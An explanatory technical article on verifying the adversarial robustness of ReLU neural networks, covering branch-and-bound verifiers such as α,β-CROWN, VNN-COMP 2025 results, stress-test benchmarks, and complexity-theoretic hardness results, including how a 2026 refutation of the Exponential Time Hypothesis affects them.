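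The solver minimises the logit of the expected class minus the logit of one rival, and repeats this for every rival. The smallest result is the worst-case margin, and the input that produces it is a weakest point of the ball. In the two-neuron network, the minimum is 2.5 with both neurons inactive and 0.5 for each of the other three settings, so the worst-case margin is 0.5. Troxell and colleagues instead use the same constraints to compute the robustness radius, by finding the smallest perturbation that makes a rival at least tie with the expected class. For this network the radius would be 1.25.

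Each extra unstable neuron doubles the number of possible settings, so a solver can't simply try them all on a large network.

### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine the fast bounds of incomplete methods with case splits. The general procedure, which *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) sets out for neural networks, is branch and bound:

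1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region, and evaluate the network at some point in it.
2. If the point is a counterexample, stop. If the lower bound is positive, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, split the region into two subproblems and repeat the procedure on each.

If no subproblems remain, the input is robust. Splitting helps because a neuron known to be active or inactive needs no relaxation. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear on the subproblem, and a linear program can find the exact minimum. The search therefore ends after finitely many splits.

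The two-neuron network needs only two splits:

| Subproblem | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | Split the first neuron |
| $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | 0.5 | Proved |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ | −0.5 | Split the second neuron |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | 0.5 | Proved |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | 0.5 | Proved |

Where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the first neuron outputs zero and only the second still needs its upper line, so the margin is at least $1.5 - (x_1 - x_2)/2$, which is never below 0.5. Where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $x_1 + x_2$, but the relaxed second neuron can still output 1 at the corner (1, 1), where its true output is 0, so the bound stays at −0.5. Splitting this region by whether the second neuron is active removes the error. The margin is then $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ if that neuron is inactive and $2.5 - 2x_1$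 if it is active, and the minimum is 0.5 in both cases.

The three proved subproblems, or leaves, cover the whole square, so the network is robust. The weakest points are those on the square's right-hand edge, where $x_1 = 1$. There the two neurons output $1 + x_2$ and $1 - x_2$, and the margin is exactly 0.5. The original linear bound, $0.5 - x_1$, is also lowest on this edge, so minimizing it locates the weakest points without any splits but underestimates their margin by 1.0.

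A verifier can also split the range of an input coordinate. Halving the range of $x_2$ raises the linear bound on each half only to about −0.17. Cutting it into four equal strips gives bounds of at least 0.1, which proves robustness with four leaves. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of a single colour value in a photograph usually changes the bound little. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

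### Tighter bounds inside the search

Each split adds a constraint, and a bound that ignores it can be unnecessarily loose. Suppose a verifier has to bound $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ on the half of the square where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The minimum there is 2.5, but over the whole square it is only 0.5. β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, handles this by adding a multiple of the constraint:

$$2.5 - x_1 - x_2 + \beta\,(x_1 + x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

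The added term is never positive on the relevant half, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole square is still a valid lower bound for that half. With $\beta = 1$ the expression equals 2.5 everywhere, so the bound is exact. The verifier adjusts $\beta$ by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes, instead of solving a linear program for every subproblem. This works well on graphics processors, which can bound a batch of subproblems at once, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes.

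Cutting planes can make some splits unnecessary. For example, the inequality $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$ proves the two-neuron network robust without any splits. α,β-CROWN can also derive cuts from subproblems it has already proved. Once it has proved that the leaf with the first neuron active and the second inactive contains no counterexample, it can add $a_1 \le a_2$ to exclude this combination from the rest of the search. Some inputs do produce this combination, but excluding them is safe because none of them is a counterexample.

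Clip-and-Verify, which the developers added in 2025, uses the linear bounds to shrink the region. The bound $0.5 - x_1$ is positive wherever $x_1$ is below 0.5, so any counterexample must lie in the strip from 0.5 to 1. On this strip both neurons' inputs range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, which lowers their upper lines. The new bound, $1.7 - 1.6x_1$, is at least 0.1 there, so a single clip proves the two-neuron network robust without splitting a neuron. For networks that certify the stability of a control system, the developers report that the method can reduce both the problem size and the total running time by more than half.

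### Guessing where a counterexample lies

If an input is not robust, a good guess at where a counterexample lies can make almost all of the search unnecessary. Many tools therefore run an attack first. NNV, for example, begins by testing a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none is a counterexample, it tries a coarse relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where feasible.

SobolBox, another 2025 entrant, relies on sampling alone. It refines the most extreme points it finds and can report that a property holds without proving it. On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification instances, the organisers counted 403 of its answers as incorrect when they accepted counterexamples within a small numerical tolerance.

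The verifier can also use the relaxation to choose points to test. If $\epsilon$ is 1.3, the linear bound for the two-neuron network is lowest where $x_1 = 1.3$. Running the network on (1.3, 0) gives a margin of −0.1, so the verifier finds a counterexample without splitting. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the verifier tests (1, 0) instead, but the true margin there is 0.5, so the network doesn't fail at that point. Such a point is called a spurious counterexample, and the verifier has to keep splitting.

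Another way to save work is to check the most likely rival class first. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan et al., 2021) computes a range for each logit over the ball, then ranks the rivals by their highest possible logit minus the lowest possible logit of the expected class. In one example, the expected class ranges from 1 to 14, and its rivals from 4 to 24, from −4 to 8 and from −11 to 0. The differences are 23, 7 and −1, so the verifier starts with the first rival and can skip the third, whose logit is always below that of the expected class.

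Ranking the classes by their logits at the reference input takes less compute, but the result does not depend on $\epsilon$. For one image of a 7, the network gave class 3 a probability of 15 percent and class 9 a probability of 6 percent. The range-based ranking put class 3 first when each pixel could change by up to five brightness steps, but class 9 first when each could change by up to seven.

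Guo and colleagues added their method to four verifiers and tested them on the first 100 MNIST test images. Classes near the top of the ranking were usually the easiest to reach. On one network at $\epsilon = 3$, however, the verifier found counterexamples for the fourth-ranked class more often than for the first, which Guo and colleagues attribute to loose ranges.

The order in which a verifier explores the subproblems of branch and bound matters too. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives each open subproblem a score between 0 and 1, its "counterexample potentiality", to guide the search. The score combines two quantities, and the user sets their relative weight:

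- **The lower bound.** The further it is below zero, the more likely the subproblem is to contain a counterexample.
- **The depth in the search tree.** Each split removes one source of relaxation error, so a negative bound deep in the tree is stronger evidence of a real failure.

A proved subproblem scores −∞, and a confirmed counterexample scores +∞ and ends the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) orders subproblems by the same two quantities.

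### Why order helps less with proofs

Suppose that one of nine rival classes can overtake the expected class and that every check takes equally long. Finding the vulnerable rival takes five checks on average in random order and one with a perfect ranking. If no rival can overtake, the verifier has to rule out all nine, whatever the order. Similarly, a proof for the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1$ has to cover all three leaves in some order.

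The results of Guo and colleagues fit this reasoning. One of their four verifiers, Neurify, already skipped impossible classes, so any improvement came from the order alone, and the largest speedup was 4.55-fold. DeepZ, which had not skipped any classes, gained far more. On a convolutional network at $\epsilon = 5$, its total time for 100 images fell from 2,362 seconds to about 11, including the time for ranking. The network was robust on all 100 images, so the order of the checks can't explain the saving. Almost all of it came from quickly proving that most of the other classes were impossible.

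These savings shrink as the ball grows, because wider logit ranges rule out fewer rival classes. On the smallest network, DeepZ's time fell from 19.2 to 1.4 seconds at $\epsilon = 1$, but only from 19.6 to 19.2 seconds at $\epsilon = 7$.

Other choices can shorten a proof. Splitting a neuron that causes a large relaxation error may close both branches at once, whereas a poor choice doubles the number of subproblems and barely improves the bounds. Information from one branch can also help close another. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, borrows a technique from logic solvers to do this. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records a rule that keeps the search from trying that combination again. The order in which branches are explored can then affect the length of a proof indirectly, since an early branch may produce a rule that is useful later.

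### Growing a robust region from its weakest points

Weakest points also show where a robust region can be extended. A perturbation ball allows every coordinate to change by up to the same amount, so the nearest decision boundary limits its size in all directions. In the two-neuron network, the tie at $x_1 = 1.25$ sets this limit, even though $x_1$ can decrease indefinitely without changing the class as long as $x_2$ stays between −1.25 and 1.25.

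Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, give each coordinate its own interval and search for a large robust box. Their system, MaRVeL, starts with a box that contains only the reference input. In each round it does the following:

1. The incomplete verifier DeepPoly rules out the rival classes that can't win anywhere in the box.
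2. A mixed-integer solver finds the weakest points for the remaining rivals.
3. MaRVeL computes the gradient of the margin at these points and takes a small step that enlarges the box while trying to keep the worst-case margin high.
4. If the new box contains a counterexample, MaRVeL goes back to the last robust box and freezes the bounds that let the counterexample in.

The gradients at the weakest points are useful because they largely determine how a small change in the box changes the worst-case margin. On the right-hand edge of the two-neuron square, away from the corners, the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0). Raising the upper limit of $x_1$ would therefore reduce the worst-case margin, but a small change in the limits of $x_2$ would not.

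In a two-dimensional example, DeepPoly ruled out eight of the nine rivals at the start, so the solver had one program to solve instead of nine. After 90 steps, the box's average width was within about 7 percent of the optimum, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen had found by an exhaustive grid search. Across their two-dimensional dataset, MaRVeL's boxes reached 93 percent of the optimal average width, while earlier methods, which used linear relaxations, reached at most 26 percent. On three image collections and a malware dataset, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods.

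The larger boxes took 19.9 times as long to compute, or 6.5 times as long if MaRVeL stopped at the first box that was not robust. To keep the running time manageable, MaRVeL uses binary variables for only some of the neurons in each layer and relaxes the others. It also freezes every bound that a counterexample crosses, although freezing one might be enough. Both shortcuts can make the final box smaller than necessary. However, gentler freezing rules produced boxes with at most 80 percent of the average width within an hour.

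### What complete verifiers can solve

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the broadest comparison of verifiers. Seven tools completed the 2025 contest, which had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in an extended track. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The teams chose from cloud machines of equal cost and had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test instances. Tools that finished within the time limit earned no bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so every benchmark had the same weight regardless of its size.

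The regular track produced these results, according to Kaulen and colleagues:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

SobolBox has a high count in the "proved" column, but those answers come without proofs. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on one design that combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

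α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the track's 2,699 instances, or 95 percent. This figure makes complete verification look easier than it is. The sentence-classification benchmark alone supplied 1,080 of the instances, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The 124 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve all came from four image benchmarks. It did worst on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, where it solved 129 of 200. The proposers had made this benchmark harder by removing every image that plain CROWN could verify. They were the α,β-CROWN team itself, which proposed at least four of the 16 regular benchmarks.

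A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel. In another benchmark, the networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance. The CIFAR-100 networks are far smaller, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but all 3,072 of their inputs can change. Vision transformers were difficult even with about 70,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 125 of 200 instances. The benchmark's proposers had already removed instances that a simple method could prove or an attack could break.

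### Robust inputs close to the boundary

Competition benchmarks rarely come with known answers, which makes it hard to study failures on robust inputs. Troxell and colleagues therefore built VeriStress-GT, a generator of instances that are robust by construction. They ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, with ten minutes for each:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | Timed out or undecided | Error or unsupported |
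|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

All the tools ran on a 32-core processor without a graphics card, which probably put those designed for graphics processors at a disadvantage.

For 31 of the instances, Troxell and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact robustness radius of a small ReLU network, then set $\epsilon$ to between 50 and 99.99 percent of that radius. The networks had 50 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 100 neurons each. Even on networks this small, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT each proved only 19 of the 31 instances, and nnenum proved 24. NeuralSAT proved the most, 27, although it did not win the competition overall.

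The two-neuron network shows why inputs like these are difficult. At 99.9 percent of its radius, the worst-case margin is only 0.0025 and the linear bound without splits is about −1.25, so a verifier has to remove almost all of the relaxation error before the bound turns positive. At half the radius, the same bound is 0.625, so the proof needs no splits.

In a second experiment, Troxell and colleagues varied the distance to the boundary directly, using networks that raise each neuron's input to a power instead of applying a ReLU. They placed each reference input 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary and stopped the ball just short of that point. With a gap of 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all five test inputs robust in about eight seconds each. Given five minutes for each input, it proved four with a gap of 0.001 and only one with a gap of 0.0001. Increasing the power from 10 to 22 at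 the widest gap also reduced the number of proofs from five to two. The number of inputs and the width of the hidden layer had little effect.

These polynomial instances have less reliable labels than the others because another part of the decision boundary could enter the ball. Troxell and colleagues checked for this only with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which does not rule it out. With only five inputs per setting, the exact success rates are also uncertain.

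Instances could also be difficult for reasons other than distance to the boundary. One type uses pairs of neurons whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one neuron in each pair must be active. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both to output zero. PyRAT proved all 14 of these instances, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved six and Marabou proved two.

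To explain such differences, Troxell and colleagues measured several properties of each instance, including:

- **Relaxation gap:** the smallest margin found by sampling minus the interval bound, divided by that smallest margin. In the two-neuron network it is (0.5 + 1.5)/0.5 = 4.
- **Unstable share:** the fraction of neurons that are unstable according to interval bounds. Here it is 100 percent.
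- **Effective dimension:** roughly, the number of input coordinates that affect the margin at a typical point. Here it is between 1 and 2 wherever the margin changes.

On an existing benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 instances had relaxation gaps of at least 200,000, far larger than all the others. On a set of convolutional networks, there were seven instances that at most two verifiers could prove, and all seven had effective dimensions above 1,000. A high unstable share had little effect on timeouts when the effective dimension was small. Troxell and colleagues don't claim that these measures fully predict running time, and they repeated few of the experiments with different random seeds.

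The difficulty of verifying a property also depends on how the network represents its function. ReluSplitter, a tool behind one of the 2025 competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are unstable but its outputs stay the same. The worst-case margin, the weakest points and the robustness radius therefore stay the same too, but the property becomes harder to verify. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 instances, and the next best tool solved 77.

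## Why exact verification is computationally hard

No complete verifier can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Better engineering can change which instances time out, but it probably can't prevent every timeout.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. coNP is the class for which every "no" answer has such a certificate.

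Deciding whether a given ball contains a counterexample is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. Deciding whether an input is robust is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is in coNP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and coNP-hard if it would give one for every problem in coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or coNP-hard problem would prove that P = NP.

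### Turning a logic formula into a network

The standard hardness proof comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula such as

$$(x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_4) \wedge (\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee x_4).$$

Reachability is the question of whether some permitted input to a network produces a permitted output. In 3-SAT, each clause needs at least one of its three literals (variables or negated variables) to be true. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so if a reachability checker could solve it, reachability is NP-hard too.

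The proof builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It uses three small parts, or gadgets:

- **Negation** computes $1 - x$.
- **Disjunction** computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ for the three literals of a clause. The result is 0 if all three are 0. Otherwise it is 1, because the ReLU stops the value from rising further when several literals are true.
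- **Conjunction** adds up the results for all the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies every one.

In the example, the input (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfies all three clauses and the network outputs 3. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) violates the last clause, so the output is 2. The output can be 3 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. Katz and colleagues therefore added a fourth gadget for each input,

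$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \delta),$$

and required its output to lie between 0 and a small constant $\delta$. They believed that this forced $x$ to be within $\delta$ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it doesn't: every $x$ from 0 to 1 passes the test. At $x = 1/2$, for example, both ReLUs output 0.

The mistake breaks the proof. If every input is 1/2, so is every literal, and the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5. Every disjunction gadget then outputs 1, so the network reaches its target even if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

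The repair by Sälzer and Lange is a gadget that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = |x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12.$$

This function is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring an output of zero restricts the input to those two values, which stand for false and true. Katz and colleagues also repaired the gadget in a later version of their paper, using a different method.

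A second gap was in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate, but didn't show that it could be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active. Fixing these states makes the network linear, so a linear program can check in polynomial time whether any permitted input produces them. Any solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of bounded length, so a short satisfying input also exists.

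Their argument also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing the states of the ReLUs, so a network with a bounded number of ReLUs is easy to verify, no matter how many inputs it has.

### Hardness for a single hidden layer

Reachability allows conditions on many outputs at once, while a robustness query only compares logits over a ball. One could hope that the simpler question is easier. However, Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and their construction carries over to robustness. For a formula with $n$ variables, the network computes

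$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| - \sum_{C} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_C),$$

where $s_C$ is the sum of the three literals in clause $C$, and every input ranges from 0 to 1. The first sum is at most $n/2$, and it reaches this value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is zero only if the literals of each clause add up to at least 1. Therefore $y$ can equal $n/2$ exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

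This becomes a robustness query if the reference input is (1/2, …, 1/2) and $\epsilon = 1/2$, so that the perturbation ball covers the whole input range. Class B has the logit $y$, and class A has the constant logit $(n-1)/2$. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, class B wins by 1/2 at that assignment. If it has none, and each clause uses three different variables, $y$ never exceeds $n/2 - 1$, so class A wins everywhere by at least 1/2. The bound also holds for inputs between 0 and 1, because moving inputs away from 0 and 1 lowers the first sum by at least as much as it can raise the sum of a violated clause.

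Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the dependence on a particular region. They start from a graph whose edges have positive and negative whole-number weights. The problem is to split its nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight, called a positive cut. This is NP-hard. Their network has one input per node and computes

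$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\right) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

If $x_i$ is 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for the others, $\varphi(x)$ is the weight of the cut between them. For any other input, each threshold between the smallest and largest coordinates separates the nodes above it from those below. Integrating the weight of this cut over all such thresholds gives $\varphi(x)$, so $\varphi(x)$ can be positive only if at least one of the cuts has positive weight.

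Scaling the input by a positive number scales $\varphi$ by the same number, so if $\varphi$ is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for any fixed set of inputs that contains a ball, however small, and for any output threshold. For a robustness query with radius $\epsilon$ around the origin, class A can have the constant logit $\epsilon$ and class B the logit $\varphi$. The maximum of $\varphi$ over the ball is at least $2\epsilon$ if a positive cut exists and 0 if not. So a smaller $\epsilon$ doesn't make verification easy in the worst case.

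Sälzer and Lange had already covered the case of one hidden layer and one output for inputs between 0 and 1, although Froese and colleagues describe it as previously open. Their new result is that the choice of input region doesn't matter.

### Why approximation can be hard too

A user might accept a robustness radius that is somewhat too small if the error has a guaranteed limit. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the smallest adversarial change to within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons and $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For a network with 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2.

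Their proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that together they contain every element. The network has one input per set and one hidden neuron per element. Every coordinate of the reference input is 0, and raising a coordinate to 1 chooses the corresponding set. A disjunction gadget for each element checks whether any chosen set contains it, and the output becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the size of the smallest adversarial change is the number of sets in the smallest cover, and approximating set cover this closely was already known to be NP-hard. With real-valued inputs, raising coordinates only partway might make the output positive with a smaller change, so the full proof adds another hidden neuron for each set.

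The theorem measures a perturbation by the sum of the changes to all coordinates. The set-cover argument wouldn't work under the maximum norm, because changing every coordinate by 1 gives a perturbation of the same size as changing only one coordinate by 1. For this norm, the cut network gives a stronger result if the inputs are unbounded. With class A's logit fixed at 1, the robustness radius is finite if the graph has a positive cut and infinite otherwise. Any algorithm that estimated the radius to within any finite factor would therefore determine whether the graph has a positive cut.

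*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because even a very poor approximation has to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one.

### Counting linear regions

A ReLU network's input space is divided into linear regions, within which each neuron stays either active or inactive and the network is linear. The two-neuron network from earlier has four, separated by the lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. A verifier could solve a linear program in every region, but the time this takes grows with the number of regions.

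With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer contributes one line, and $k$ lines divide the plane into at most $1 + k + k(k-1)/2$ pieces. For 100 neurons this is 5,051, whereas the number of conceivable combinations of neuron states is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Most combinations never occur. With $d$ inputs, a layer of $n$ neurons creates at most on the order of $n^d$ regions. Each further hidden layer can divide every existing region into that many again. A network with $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer but not the input, has $\ell - 1$ hidden layers, so the total is on the order of

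$$n^{(\ell-1)d}.$$

The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm that lists all the regions layer by layer and solves the verification problem in roughly this time, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network's description. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of inputs and layers, but the exponent grows quickly as either number increases. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives a bound of $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. Current tools can verify the standard properties of these networks within two minutes, so they don't list every possible region. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the bound is too large to be useful.

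Exact verification could be faster if $d$ didn't have to be in the exponent of $N$, the size of the problem. For $d = 10$ and $N = 1{,}000$, a running time of $2^d \cdot N$ is about a million steps, while $N^d$ is $10^{30}$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to $d$ if some algorithm solves it in at most $f(d)$ times a fixed power of $N$ steps, where $f$ can be any function. Such an algorithm could be fast for networks with few inputs.

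Froese and colleagues show that positivity, the question of whether a network's output is positive at any input, is probably not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the input dimension $d$. They prove that it is W[1]-hard with respect to $d$ for networks with one hidden layer. If positivity were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in the class W[1] would be too, and complexity theorists believe that some of them are not.

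Their proof starts from a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours, and asks for one node of each colour such that edges join all the chosen nodes to each other. This is a $k$-coloured clique. The network has just $k$ inputs, one per colour, and works as follows:

1. Each node gets a whole number from a set in which all pairwise sums are different, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8.
2. For each colour, a function of that colour's input rises to 1 in a narrow spike at the number of every node of that colour. It is zero elsewhere.
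3. For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs has a spike wherever the sum belongs to an edge. Because all the sums are different, each one identifies a single edge.
4. The network adds up all these functions.

Each spike needs three ReLUs. If the graph has a $k$-coloured clique, the network's maximum output is $k + k(k-1)/2$, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower. After subtracting a suitable constant, the output is positive for some input exactly when the clique exists. The number of inputs equals the clique size, so a fast algorithm for networks with few inputs would also quickly find small cliques in large graphs, which is W[1]-hard.

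The hardness results get stronger with depth. With $\ell - 1$ hidden layers, positivity is W[$\ell-1$]-hard, and these classes are believed to get harder as $\ell$ grows. If the depth can grow, positivity is NP-hard even with a single input.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method. They showed that the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when the number of inputs is fixed. Both lower bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$.

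OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which an internal model found independently. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

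The effect on each verification result depends on what it assumed:

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time complete verifier | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time estimate of the smallest change within about $\ln n$ | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Positivity with one hidden layer is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| Exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs or layers | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
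| Explicit running-time bound for estimating the smallest change | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The hardness proofs need no assumption, since they only show that one problem is at least as hard as another. Concluding that no fast algorithm exists does require an assumption. FPT ≠ W[1] used to be argued from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it, but now it has to be conjectured separately.

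None of this provides a faster verifier. The lower bounds showed that no faster algorithm exists if the hypothesis is true. With the hypothesis false, they don't rule out a faster algorithm, but one may still not exist. Computational Complexity makes the same point about the hypothesis's consequences in general.

Translating a verification problem into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm isn't promising either. According to the blog post, the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because the translation needs too many extra variables. Translating ReLU verification would probably also need too many, since the translation would have to represent the network's arithmetic bit by bit.

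Even for 3-SAT itself, the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula.

### Finding the weakest point is as hard as verification

It might seem easier to find the weakest point of a ball than to prove something about every point in it. For exact answers, it isn't:

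1. The reference input is robust exactly when the margin at the weakest point is positive.
2. One run of the network gives the margin at any known point.
3. So an algorithm that always returns the exact weakest point needs only one more run to decide robustness.
4. Deciding robustness is coNP-hard.
5. If the algorithm always took polynomial time, P would equal NP.

The second premise requires that the weakest point can be written with a reasonable number of digits. This is true because the margin is linear on each region, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of one of them, and that corner is the solution of a linear program. The third premise requires that the algorithm always finds the weakest point. If it sometimes returns another point, a positive margin there doesn't prove that the input is robust, although a negative margin still proves that it isn't.

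Conversely, a complete verifier can find the worst-case margin by repeatedly checking whether the margin stays above some value throughout the ball, halving the range of possible values each time. In the two-neuron network with $\epsilon = 1$, it would confirm that the margin stays above 0.25, then find that it doesn't stay above 0.75, and so close in on 0.5. To locate the weakest point, the verifier can cut the ball in half, keep a half with the smaller worst-case margin, and repeat. The number of calls to the verifier grows only with the number of inputs and the precision required, so verifying robustness and finding the weakest point are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

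Similarly, if reference inputs are ranked by their exact robustness radius and one of them has a known radius of $\epsilon$, every input ranked above it is robust at $\epsilon$ and doesn't need to be checked by a verifier.

Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time method must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or leave a question open. Attacks miss some counterexamples, and relaxations fail to prove that some robust inputs are robust. The one-layer formula network shows how little information a fast test may have. At its reference input, class A leads by $(n-1)/2$ for every formula, so the logit margin doesn't indicate whether the input is robust, and neither do the gradients there or at nearby points. As long as no coordinate moves by more than 1/6, the literals of each clause add up to at least 1 and the clause terms remain zero. Two formulas with the same number of variables therefore give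 networks with identical outputs throughout this smaller ball, although the reference input may be robust at $\epsilon = 1/2$ for one network and not for the other.

### Are trained networks worst cases?

A hardness proof requires only one family of difficult networks, such as networks built to encode logic formulas. It doesn't show how often difficult cases occur among networks trained to recognise images or steer aircraft.

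There is good evidence that many trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case. On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact radius, in less than a ten-thousandth of the time Reluplex needed. The difficulty also depends on how many neurons are unstable. If only 15 are unstable over the ball, a verifier needs to solve at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ linear programs for each rival class, however large the network is.

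However, hard instances don't depend on special weights that no real network would have. Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias must be zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. This holds for any choice of the two nonzero numbers, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a particular combination such as −1, 1/2 and 1.

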